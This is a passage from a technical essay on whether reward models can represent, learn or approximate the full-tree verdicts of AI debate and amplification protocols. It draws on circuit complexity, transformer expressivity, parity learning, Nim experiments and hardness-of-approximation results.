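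A single forward pass may also be unable to compute some verdicts from the transcript. Suppose the judge must decide whether a list of if-then rules leads to a contradiction. This takes polynomial time, but the problem is P-complete, so it is among the hardest in P, and a TC⁰ circuit for it would put all of P in TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is unknown whether TC⁰ equals P. If the two differ, as most researchers expect, one forward pass has too few consecutive steps to reproduce some polynomial-time judges, even when the network is given the whole debate.

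### Freely chosen weights

The proof that one forward pass cannot decide PSPACE depends on uniformity. Without uniformity, a family of transformers can have uncomputable answers built in, as P/poly allows. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls non-uniform transformers unrealistically powerful.

Trained networks don't fit the uniform or the non-uniform model well. The uniform model assumes that a logarithmic-memory algorithm generates the weights, but nobody generates them that way. The non-uniform model allows answers that no program can compute, which no training run will produce. The non-uniform model is still safer for an impossibility claim because it allows every possible setting of the weights, but mathematicians have proved far less about it.

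In October 2025, Gajulapalli and colleagues described Ryan Williams's theorem as the best lower bound of this kind. It shows that NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP, does not fit inside ACC⁰. ACC⁰ is AC⁰ with added gates that count modulo a fixed number, and it lies inside TC⁰. Since NEXP contains PSPACE, a proof that PSPACE lies outside non-uniform TC⁰ would improve on Williams's theorem. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) also lists the claim that NEXP lies outside NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰, as unproved. As of these 2025 accounts, nobody had ruled out that one forward pass, with freely chosen weights and polynomial width, could compute every full-tree verdict in PSPACE.

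For circuits of unrestricted depth, the known lower bounds are small. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the record for a problem in P as about 3.5n gates. It also reports that OpenAI has found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. If the algorithm is correct, it yields the first better-than-linear lower bound for E^NP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n) with free answers to NP questions. Some problem in that class would need on the order of n·√(log n) gates, and a bound of n·log n would still be open. Refuting such a widely used hypothesis would justify some caution about conjectured lower bounds in general, but it would not refute P ≠ NP or the third premise.

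Chukhin and colleagues' main theorem shows that at least one of two long-sought lower bounds is true, without showing which. The first is that NE, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs checkable in time 2^O(n), requires circuits of nearly the largest possible size. The second is a version of a conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. Like the proof of Kannan's theorem, the argument splits into cases and reaches a definite conclusion without identifying the hard problem.

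Lower bounds stated directly for transformers face similar obstacles. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) allows arbitrary weights and precision but covers only one-layer networks. In one task, the first input symbol specifies a position, and the network must report whether that position holds a 1. A one-layer transformer cannot do this at every input length n unless the size of its internal vectors or final processing stage grows as some power of n. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, lower bounds for deeper transformers in which every position can attend to every other would imply lower bounds for a family of circuits that existing methods cannot handle.

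The shortage of lower bounds also limits what researchers can prove about debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if some problem in NP required a judge to read log₂ n + 6 bits of a debate, circuits for it would need at least 8n gates. The highest lower bound they cite is about 5n, and it covers a narrower set of gates than Chukhin and colleagues allow. Proving even this small requirement on the judge would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

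### Writing, looping and padding

Instead of answering after a single pass, a language model can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back. Some trained judges do this before they score. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute.

With a number of steps proportional to log n, the transformer stays within L, so it gains little. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can track the state of any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input once. With polynomially many steps, transformers decide exactly the problems in P. They can decide every problem in P because they can simulate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps to record what it did. To find the symbol now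 under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the head's past moves to get its current position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote. Transformers cannot decide problems outside P this way, because each pass takes polynomial time and there are only polynomially many passes.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that writes t intermediate steps can decide only problems solvable with memory of order t + log n. If developers fix the budget at nᶜ steps for some constant c, the space hierarchy theorem again guarantees that the transformer cannot decide some problem in PSPACE. But if c can be chosen separately for each problem, transformers can decide every problem in P, and no one has proved that P is smaller than PSPACE. If the weights can also be chosen freely, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024)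 shows that T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates, so polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P/poly. The only remaining obstacle to representing the verdict is then the third premise of the original argument.

Recent papers have studied more efficient ways of adding computation. One is padding, which appends filler tokens to the input so that the network can do more work in parallel. Svete and colleagues prove that with polynomially many filler tokens and logarithmic precision, a uniform fixed-depth transformer computes exactly uniform TC⁰. Wider vectors, higher precision or a different form of attention don't change this, but more depth does. If the network runs a block of its layers repeatedly, on the order of (log n)ᵈ times, it reaches the class TCᵈ, whose circuits have depth of that order. Together, the classes TCᵈ for all d make up NC, the problems that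 many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. NC problems need only polylogarithmic memory, so these networks, too, provably can't solve every problem in PSPACE.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) combines attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state through the text, and shows that padded models of this type can express everything in NC¹, a class that researchers believe is larger than TC⁰. Transformers can also be looped many more times than a power of log n. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) collects results showing that looped transformers can carry out polynomial-time computations in general, and that with the same number of iterations they can do any deterministic computation that a written chain of thought can. None of these changes lets a model solve problems outside P in polynomial time.

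| Type of transformer | What it can decide | Proved to miss part of PSPACE? |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, uniform | At most uniform TC⁰ | Yes |
| Padded, looped (log n)ᵈ times, uniform | Uniform TCᵈ | Yes |
| nᶜ written steps, with c fixed | At most what memory of order nᶜ + log n allows | Yes |
| Any polynomial number of written steps | P | No, this needs P ≠ PSPACE |
| One pass, weights free for each length | At most non-uniform TC⁰ | Not as of October 2025 |
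| Polynomially many written steps, weights free for each length | P/poly | No, this needs the third premise |
| Unlimited written steps | Every problem an algorithm can decide | No, it reaches all of PSPACE |

In the last row, the network can have a fixed size. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite proofs that a single transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine, so in principle a fixed set of weights could search an entire debate tree. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) analyses a model that uses less memory by calling itself on subproblems. Each call has its own workspace and returns only its result. The paper proves that a constant-size transformer can carry out each step. Such a model could search a debate tree with polynomial memory, although it might take exponentially many calls.

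The time allowed for each score matters more than the number of parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal remark that even polynomially many passes through a large transformer are probably impractical. To check the number of primes below 2⁶⁴ with the counting method that Irving and colleagues cite, a reward model would have to write billions of tokens for one score.

### What finite size rules out

The complexity-class results apply to families of networks whose inputs grow without limit, but a deployed reward model has a fixed size and a maximum input length. Any problem with a maximum input length has finitely many possible questions, so a large enough network could store all the answers. The class results therefore don't establish whether a particular network is large enough for inputs of a particular length.

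Counting gives a limit that does apply to a single network. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so with a fixed architecture and deterministic output, the network can compute at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) different functions. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions on n input bits, because a function can give either answer on each of the 2ⁿ inputs. For n = 44, 2ⁿ is about 1.76 × 10¹³, which is larger than the number of bits in the weights. The network can therefore represent almost none of the functions on 44 bits (less than six characters of ordinary text), at most one in 2^(1.59 × 10¹²). A network a thousand times larger reaches the same limit at 54 bits. Writing out its reasoning doesn't raise the limit, because the same weights determine everything the network writes.

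This counting argument has little bearing on debate. Claude Shannon used the same kind of counting in 1949 to show that most functions need exponentially large circuits, but nobody has used it to identify a particular natural function that does. Almost all the functions it excludes have no pattern, so no description of them is much shorter than the full table of answers. V has a short description whenever its judge does. In the prime-counting debate, a page or two of code can specify the judge, and a few more lines can search every possible debate. The weights can easily store such a program, but the network doesn't have time to run it. A human judge would take far more space to describe, but a network that predicts transcript verdicts has to store an approximation of the judge anyway.

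Stored answers can replace some computation time when inputs are short. If the trillion parameters held only prime counts, they would have room for 2.5 × 10¹¹ counts of 64 bits each. If these were spaced evenly below 2⁶⁴, they would be about 74 million numbers apart. To check a claimed total, the network would only have to count the primes between the question's upper limit and a nearby point with a stored count. That is far less work than counting over the whole range, but still too much for one quick pass. For 128-bit limits, the same storage leaves gaps of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ numbers, which are too large for the table to help.

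The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a related objection in the discussion of Hubinger's 2020 post on alignment proposals. Another commenter had argued that debate and amplification at their optimum would solve problems outside P, which no machine we can build could do, so safety arguments about the optimum don't establish that any buildable system is safe. Shah replied that complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, not what a person or machine with limited resources can solve. He said he can solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though SAT is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. He also pointed out that if humans could solve everything in P and machines nothing outside it, no machine could solve a problem that humans can't.

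Shah is right that a problem's complexity class does not determine whether a given network can answer a given set of questions, so the table above does not imply that a particular reward model must get a particular verdict wrong. A judge's decision may also take polynomial time and still be too much work for any person or network. But the rate of growth still matters to anyone hoping a larger network will solve the problem. In the prime example, doubling the number of digits squares the time needed without a debate. With growth like that, a bigger network would soon fall behind as the questions grew, unless they had some structure it could exploit.

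### Preferences that no score can express

A reward model can also fail for a reason unrelated to computing power. Developers often train it on comparisons between two responses, and the comparisons may not be consistent with any assignment of scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses to one prompt. Across all annotators, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time.

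In the usual training method, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that one beats the other, and a probability of two-thirds requires a difference of log 2. The three differences around the cycle would therefore have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any three scores, these differences add up to zero, so no network of any size can match all three probabilities.

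A richer network can make this problem more visible. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as if they were the same, and the other from preferences that no scores can fit. In their example, a network that can't distinguish the first response from the third must give both the same score and predict an even split, although annotators prefer the third. A network that can distinguish all three avoids that error but then has to fit the whole cycle, which no scores can do. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest when the network's internal representation had an intermediate number of dimensions.

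When debaters defend rival answers, as in the vacation debate, the results can form a cycle. Alaska might beat Bali, Bali might beat a third destination, and the third might beat Alaska. The full-tree verdict V(q, a) cannot contain such a cycle, because it assigns a number to each answer. A network that reads both answers could represent the cycle, but it would no longer give the policy a single score for each answer.

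## Whether training can find a network that computes the verdict

Even if some setting of a network's weights computes the verdict, training still has to find it. Developers start from random or pretrained weights, run the network on labelled examples, and repeatedly shift the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This method, called gradient descent, can fail completely on functions that a very small network could compute.

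### Parity and gradient descent

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) compares ways of training a network on a parity task. Each input is a string of d bits, and its label is whether the bits in a secret set of d/2 positions include an odd or even number of 1s. A network with the positions built in only needs to count, but training has to discover the positions from the labels. Any two different sets of positions give labels that agree on exactly half of all strings, so a network with 15 of 16 positions right predicts no better than chance.

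The gradient carries almost no information about the secret set. Let χ_S(x) be the label of string x, +1 or −1, when the secret set is S, and let g(x) be the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight. If training minimizes squared error over all strings, S affects the gradient only through the average of χ_S(x)·g(x). The functions χ_S are orthonormal, so the squares of these averages, summed over all M possible sets, are at most the average of g(x)². Their mean square is therefore at most 1/M of the average of g(x)². For 32 bits there are about 600 million sets of 16 positions, which makes the useful part of the gradient roughly 25,000 times smaller than g. For 256 bits the factor is about 10³⁸, and rounding errors would be far larger than the useful part.

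The same argument covers *statistical-query* learning, in which the algorithm can obtain the average of any function of an example and its label, up to a small error, but has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent on a full dataset works this way. Wies and colleagues use a 2017 result by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and coauthors to show that the error stays near one half unless the number of gradient updates is exponential in d.

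Other methods learn parity easily. Each labelled string gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions are in the set, and slightly more than d random examples are usually enough to identify the set. Averaging over the examples hides this information. Wies and colleagues note that the impossibility proof doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. It can learn parities from specially constructed starting weights, but nobody would construct them without already knowing what kind of function to look for.

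### Functions that hide a key

If pseudorandom functions exist, a small network can compute them perfectly, but no efficient training method can learn them from examples. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute with its secret key, which the network could hold in its weights. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips, however many examples it sees. A learner that predicted new outputs noticeably better than chance could be used to distinguish them. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 how to build pseudorandom functions from standard cryptographic assumptions.

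One can use such a function to construct a debate that is easy to judge but whose verdict is impossible to learn from questions and answers alone. Suppose a public record determines a key without revealing it, and every question asks for one output bit of the pseudorandom function with that key. A debater who holds the key states it, and the judge checks it against the record and computes the bit. A small network can compute the full-tree verdict, but a reward model trained only on questions, proposed bits and verdicts will do no better than chance on new questions. A learner that also reads the debates gets the key from the first one.

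This example shows that training can fail to find a network that computes the verdict even when the judge's task is easy and the verdict has a small circuit. It doesn't predict how a real reward model will perform, because human judgments are presumably not pseudorandom.

### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one heap, and whoever takes the last token wins. As in a debate, the full-tree verdict on a position is the side that wins under best play. Finding this verdict usually takes a long search, but in Nim a simple rule gives it.

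The *nim-sum* is the result of writing the heap sizes in binary and adding them without carrying. The player to move loses exactly when it is zero. Riis gives the example of heaps of 3, 5 and 6, or 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Every column contains an even number of 1s, so the nim-sum is zero and the player to move is losing. If she reduces the 5 to 4, the nim-sum becomes 001, and her opponent has to return it to zero by changing one heap. Adding 001 without carrying to each of 3, 4 and 6 gives 2, 5 and 7. Only the change from 3 to 2 removes tokens, so he makes that move. If she then takes the whole heap of 6, leaving 2 and 4, he reduces the 4 to 2. After that, he copies each of her moves in the other heap until he takes the last token.

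Each binary digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column, so evaluating a position means computing a few parities, which AC⁰ circuits can't do on large boards. Riis proves that a certain kind of network is confined to AC⁰, so it cannot find a winning move in every winning position across all board sizes. The proof uses positions with one heap of 2 and many heaps of 0 or 1. The only winning move there is to take two tokens from the heap of 2 if the number of heaps of 1 is even, and one token if it is odd.

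The theorem applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers and on-off units. The weights must be nonnegative, and both the weights and the firing thresholds must come from a grid of values that stays the same as the board grows. Under these restrictions, a bounded number of inputs is always enough to make a unit fire, so no unit can count. Ordinary networks, with signed weights and normalization layers, don't meet these conditions. Riis presents the result as a limit on what such networks can represent, and says that AC⁰ doesn't determine what is learnable in practice.

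### Training networks to play Nim

Experiments with ordinary networks have also gone badly. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a small recurrent network in the style of AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go. The program plays itself, choosing moves with a search guided by the network, and the network learns to predict which moves the search rated highest and who won. Its value output, an estimate of who is winning, is the closest counterpart to a reward model that scores a position without a debate.

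| Heaps at the start | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| the same and 11 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| the same and 11, 13 | 645,120 | near 50%, the level of guessing |

On seven heaps, the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for roughly 420 rounds of training before levelling off, and its training error fell, but its verdicts remained close to guesses. A developer who watched only the rating and the training error would have thought training was working. Search didn't always correct the network's mistakes. In one five-heap position, the network put 97.4% of its probability on a losing move, and search still hadn't found the winning move after more than four million simulations.

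Zhou and Riis blame parity, and they ran two control experiments on the five-heap board. In one, they replaced the network with lookup tables, which roughly doubled the accuracy of its move choices. But the tables' estimates of who was winning were only about as accurate as the network's, and the network's value output had already done well on five heaps. This control supports their explanation for moves but gives little support for verdicts. In the other control, each player could take only from certain heaps, which makes taking one token at a time the best strategy. The network learned this within ten rounds. That game doesn't involve parity, but it is also much simpler than Nim in every other way. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they didn't search exhaustively over architectures and settings, and they don't claim to have proved that such methods cannot master Nim.

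Self-play also produces wrong labels, because a weak player often loses from a winning position. Riis avoided this problem by training on a million positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 tokens, each labelled with all its winning moves. One network saw only the current board. Another network also saw the board before the opponent's last move, and this earlier board always had a nim-sum of zero. The extra board makes the task much easier. The opponent has changed only one heap, so the current nim-sum is the XOR of that heap's old and new sizes.

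The network given one board chose a winning move about 8% of the time throughout training. The network given two reached 54% after 23 passes through the data, 99% after 67, and 99.998% by the 178th. At the 54% stage, 46,204 of its 46,206 errors on the test set were only in the last binary digit of the change to the heap. So even with ideal labels and the useful information in its input, the network took a long time to learn that digit.

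These results come from one run of each network with one random seed, and the two-board network had 20,480 more weights. The experiment also doesn't show whether the one-board network failed because of training or because of its size. That network had two hidden layers of 256 units, enough to compute the four parities in the nim-sum, but choosing a legal winning move requires more units. Riis doesn't guarantee that any of his constructions can be learned, and leaves open whether self-play would discover the two-board strategy. A pretrained language model would have a very different starting point, since the nim-sum rule may appear many times in its training data.

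Riis also tested a way around the one-board limit that resembles running a debate. He trained a network to imitate four simple playing rules, and a controller used them to play simulated games from the position being judged. With exact play, the winner under each rule reveals one bit of the nim-sum. The controller correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as winning or losing, using an average of 2.87 simulated games, while a single rule was right 76.8% of the time. The controller got the missing information by simulating games when judging, which is the kind of computation a reward model is supposed to avoid.

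### Labels on intermediate steps

Parity becomes easy to learn when the training data include partial results. Wies and colleagues pair up the secret positions and label the parity of each pair, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. For 32 bits with 16 secret positions, this gives 15 labels instead of one. Each label depends on only two earlier bits, so the network no longer has to find all 16 positions at once. Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network then learns the task with a number of examples and gradient updates polynomial in d.

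In their experiment, a transformer the size of BERT-base, a standard language model of the time, learned the task on inputs of up to 256 bits when trained with partial results. Without partial results, it had learned nothing about 32-bit strings after more than two million updates. They also cite a similar effect in addition, where a language model's accuracy on eight-digit numbers rose from about 35% to over 99% when its training data included the working. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient update if it receives the correct partial results during training.

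Wies and colleagues extend their theorem to every problem in P. Any such problem has a polynomial-size circuit, and the partial results are the values of its gates, listed so that each gate comes after its inputs. Even pseudorandom functions, which are in P, become learnable with this kind of supervision, because the gate values show how the computation uses the key.

During training, the network is given the correct value at every earlier step, but in use it must rely on the values it computed itself. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps. A chain of 1,000 steps will therefore be right at least 99% of the time if each step fails no more than once in 100,000. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for chains with random steps, where learning M steps to accuracy ε reduces to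 learning single steps to accuracy ε/M. For deterministic chains, *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) shows that if the single-step rule comes from a simple enough class, the number of labelled chains needed doesn't grow with their length. These last two results concern the number of examples needed and don't guarantee that gradient descent will be fast.

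All of this assumes that the network writes out the partial results each time it is used, and a full-tree verdict may have exponentially many.

### What debate and amplification label

In the basic protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit for the answer, which is nearly the same data that Wies and colleagues train on. If Alice is honest, these values are a complete set of intermediate labels, but a developer who keeps only the question, the answer and the winner discards them. The prime-counting debate provides far fewer labels, because it reveals only one count at each level of the tree, and it includes false counts whenever Alice is lying.

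Amplification labels subquestions as well as final questions. In the permutation task of Christiano and colleagues, the model X learns where an item is after 20, 10 or fewer applications of the rule as well as after 40. The theorems on written-out steps apply most directly to H′, the network that imitates the human, because H′ is given the answers to the subquestions and X is not. Labels on easier questions resemble intermediate supervision, but they will help X only if what it learns from them carries over to harder questions, and the theorems don't establish that it does. The theorems become relevant to X if developers let it write out subquestions and answers before its final answer, but X is then working through part of the tree each time.

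The labels are also less reliable because amplification takes subanswers from X, whereas Wies and colleagues assume that every partial result is correct. Zhou and Riis report that in their earlier experiments, a modest rate of wrong labels reduced parity learning to random guessing on strings of moderate length.

In practice a human can also choose which subquestions to label. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) studies a similar setting, in which a learner can request the correct state after any step of a long computation and each request counts equally. For many simple machines that update a state as they read their input, the learner needs far fewer of these labels than there are steps. These computations are single chains, so it is unclear how much of the result would carry over to a branching tree of questions.

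### Distillation with access to the teacher

In all these cases the learner sees only data that the teacher produces. If the teacher is itself a network, developers can also look inside it. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines *PAC-distillation* to study when this helps. The distiller receives a source model f, with full access to its weights, and random inputs from an unknown distribution. It must find a model g in some target class, for example small networks or decision trees, for which

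Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

is small on inputs from that distribution. PAC-learning, the standard model of learning from examples, has the same goal but provides only f's labels on the sampled inputs. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", since the method may leave a small error and may occasionally fail. A distiller can always ignore the weights, so distillation is never harder than learning, and sometimes it is far easier. A network that computes a pseudorandom function is unlearnable from its outputs, but anyone holding its weights can simply copy it.

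Boix-Adserà's main example is a network that has implicitly learned a decision tree with s nodes on d input bits, where a decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. The fastest guaranteed algorithm he cites for learning such a tree from random examples takes time d^(O(log s)), which grows faster than any polynomial. He gives a polynomial-time method for extracting the tree from the network, assuming that the inputs are uniformly random and that each partial path through the tree is represented as a weighted sum of the network's activations. For other input distributions, the time also grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

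He also proves that if the target class can match every source model as closely as desired, the number of examples needed is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε for error ε and failure probability δ, however complicated the models are. For an error of 1% and a 1% chance of failure, this is about 460 times a constant. But the proof gives no efficient way to find g. If the target class contains no close match, which is likely for a small reward model and a full-tree verdict, the number of examples needed can be much larger, and in some cases no finite number is enough.

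A debate has no weights that compute its full-tree verdict, V. The judge's program and the rules of the debate define V exactly, so in theory training might need few examples, but computing V would still be infeasible. The method for decision trees doesn't transfer either, because it needs a network whose activations already contain the intermediate results, and a debate tree has exponentially many. Trained debaters are more promising, because a debater that plays well must represent, to some degree, which claims it can defend. Developers might be able to extract that information from its activations, though it would be only the debater's estimate of V. In amplification, developers can copy X's weights from one round to the next but have no weights to copy for the human.

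Developers can, however, choose which inputs to ask a debate or a question tree about. This makes parity trivial to learn, because strings with a single 1 reveal the secret positions one by one, so d questions are enough. Pseudorandom functions remain hard to learn even when developers choose the questions.

### Guarantees for smooth rewards

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a deep reward model trained on comparisons approaches the best possible choices as the data grow. They measure its *regret*, the average true reward lost by picking the response that the model scores highest instead of the truly best one. With N comparisons and inputs described by d numbers, the regret shrinks at least as fast as

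N^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))).

β measures how smooth the true reward is. When β is 1, a small change in the input can change the reward only by a proportionally small amount. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly people prefer the best response. If β is 1 and preferences are as clear as possible, halving this bound takes 2^(d+2) times as many comparisons. For ten input dimensions (d = 10), that is about 4,000 times as many, or about 69 billion times as many with no assumption about how clear preferences are.

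Debate verdicts are clear, since a correct answer beats a wrong one outright, but they are less smooth, because a small change to the question can flip the verdict. The claim that there are 7 primes up to 16 is false, but becomes true if 16 is changed to 17. In Nim, every legal move from a losing position produces a winning one. Likewise, the verdict at the top of a deep tree can depend on a single leaf.

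Whether such a verdict counts as smooth depends on how one encodes the question. If upper limits below 2⁶⁴ are scaled to numbers between 0 and 1, neighbouring questions are about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ apart, and a verdict that flips between them is extremely steep. If each binary digit is a separate input, any two questions are at least a distance of 1 apart, and a function with β equal to 1 can fit all the verdicts without changing quickly. Parity satisfies the smoothness assumption in the same way. But d is then at least 64, and halving the bound takes 2⁶⁶ times as much data, which is four times the number of possible upper limits. Assuming a larger β improves the exponent, but the full bound also contains a factor that grows with d^β. A deeply recursive verdict can therefore meet the smoothness assumption without the bound providing a useful guarantee.

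A pretrained network might represent each question by a few numbers such that the verdict changes slowly as they change, which would make the bound informative. For a verdict like the prime count, however, computing those numbers would already require most of the computation needed for the verdict.

Luo and colleagues also define their reward model as the network of a given shape that best fits the comparisons. Their theorem assumes that training finds this network, but gradient descent fails to find it for parity with a secret set of positions.

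## Whether a cheap approximation to the verdict exists

A reward model that cannot compute the full-tree verdict V exactly might still approximate it well enough to train a policy. An approximation can match V on most questions from some distribution, come close to V on every question, or abstain on some questions and match V on the rest. A method that uses little compute can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

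### Approximating the count of primes

Around a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, so summing 1/ln t over all t up to x gives a good estimate of the number of primes up to x. The continuous version of this sum is the logarithmic integral, li(x), which a computer can evaluate in well under a second. At x = 10¹⁹, li(x) exceeds the true count of about 2.34 × 10¹⁷ by about 100 million, an error of less than one part in a billion.

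This is enough for a reward model to decide whether a claimed count is within 1% of the truth, unless the claim falls almost exactly on the 1% boundary. It isn't enough to decide whether a count is exact, because tens of millions of whole numbers remain plausible. If the verdict V is a plain yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, rounding an estimate that is always off by less than one half gives V itself. Approximating V closely on every question can therefore save work only when the judge gives graded scores, for instance for how close a count is to the truth.

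Being right on most questions may be trivial or very hard, depending on the questions. If the claimed counts are random whole numbers below 10¹⁸, a scorer that rejects every claim is wrong on average once in 10¹⁸ claims. If half the claims are exact and the rest are off by one, the same scorer is right half the time, and the formula doesn't improve on that.

Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, li(x) differs from the true count of primes up to x by less than √x · ln x / (8π), which is about 5.5 billion at x = 10¹⁹. A scorer that may abstain can reject any claimed count further than that from li(x) and abstain on the rest. This scorer makes no errors if the hypothesis is true, but it can't confirm a correct count.

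### Debate values that are hard to approximate

For some debates with graded outcomes, approximating the result is as hard as computing it. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved this in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* by studying a verifier that reads only a few randomly chosen bits of a debate. As in the debate theorem, Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. If the answer is yes, Alice can make the verifier always accept. If it is no, Bob can keep the probability of acceptance to at most one half.

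Probabilistically checkable debate systems decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, even when the verifier tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits, however long the debate is. In the cross-examination protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge never errs but has to read more bits as the problem grows.

In an ordinary transcript, a lie might occupy a single bit, and reading a few bits at random would almost always miss it. The debaters therefore write their moves in an error-correcting code, so that even a small change to a move changes a large share of the text. At the end, Alice adds a proof that the original judge would have ruled for her, or that Bob encoded a move badly. She writes this proof in a format that lets a few random checks reveal errors.

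Condon and colleagues then convert the debate into a game on a logical formula. Each variable stands for one bit of the debate, and Alice and Bob take turns setting them. The formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions on the variables holds. Alice tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible, and Bob tries to stop her. Because the verifier tosses so few coins, the tosses have only polynomially many outcomes, and a small group of clauses can express what the verifier checks for each outcome.

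If the answer to the original question is yes, Alice can satisfy every clause. If it is no, Bob can make at least half the groups fail. If each group has ten clauses, that means at least one clause in 20 fails, so the share Alice can satisfy is either 100% or at most 95%. Any method that always estimated this share to within two percentage points would solve the original PSPACE problem.

A rougher estimate can still be easy to compute. If every clause contains at least one variable that Alice controls, a polynomial-time algorithm can find settings for her variables that satisfy at least half the clauses whatever Bob does. That gives the value of the game to within a factor of two, although some closer approximation is PSPACE-hard. For other games, even very rough estimates are hard. One is based on naming countries, where each name must begin with the last letter of the one before. The players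 move a marker along the edges of a network and may use each edge only once. Estimating how long one player can keep the game going is PSPACE-hard even to within a factor of nᶜ, for some constant c above zero.

An approximation might still be much faster than an exact solution if the conversion makes the problem much larger. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, estimates that the 1995 approach increases the size at least cubically. If solving the formula game exactly took 2ⁿ steps, cubic growth would guarantee only that approximating it takes at least about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which is about a thousand when n is 1,000. Drucker's construction increases the size only by a factor that is a power of log n, so if solving the game exactly takes exponential time, approximating it closely takes nearly exponential time.

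Replacing Bob with an opponent who plays at random doesn't help. Adi Shamir proved that any PSPACE problem has a debate against a random opponent in which Alice's best strategy wins with certainty if the answer is yes and at most half the time if it is no. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, study versions in which the verifier again reads only a few bits. If both debaters play at random, about 2,500 simulated debates are enough to estimate Alice's win rate with a typical error of one percentage point, but that rate is a poor guide to who would win under best play.

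A verifier with a debate to read loses little by abstaining, because it can try again with new coin tosses. In the 1995 paper, Condon and colleagues combine a debate about whether the answer is yes with another about whether it is no. The verifier announces a winner if its check shows that either claim is false, and otherwise abstains. Under best play, it never names the wrong winner, and it reaches a decision at least half the time on every question. A reward model that sees only the question and answer can't retry, so it has to abstain on whole questions. How often it does so depends on which questions it receives.

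### Problems that are hard on average

All of these results concern the worst case, and hard cases may be rare. For example, deciding whether three colors are enough to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match is NP-complete. But if each possible connection is present with probability one half, a large network almost certainly contains four points that are all connected to one another. A computer can find them quickly, which proves that three colors are not enough. Average-case complexity, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1986, is the theory of what efficient algorithms can achieve on a given distribution of inputs.

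For some problems, random inputs are as hard as the worst ones. Richard Lipton showed this in 1991 for the *permanent*, a quantity calculated from an n × n table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Computing it is at least as hard as counting the objects that pass any given polynomial-time check, which includes counting primes.

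Suppose an algorithm computes the permanent correctly for most random n × n tables, working modulo a prime p of at least n + 2. Someone who needs the permanent of a particular table A can pick a random table R and run the algorithm on A + tR for n + 1 different nonzero values of t. Each of these tables, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the algorithm is probably right about it. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 correct values determine it. Setting t to zero in this polynomial gives the permanent of A.

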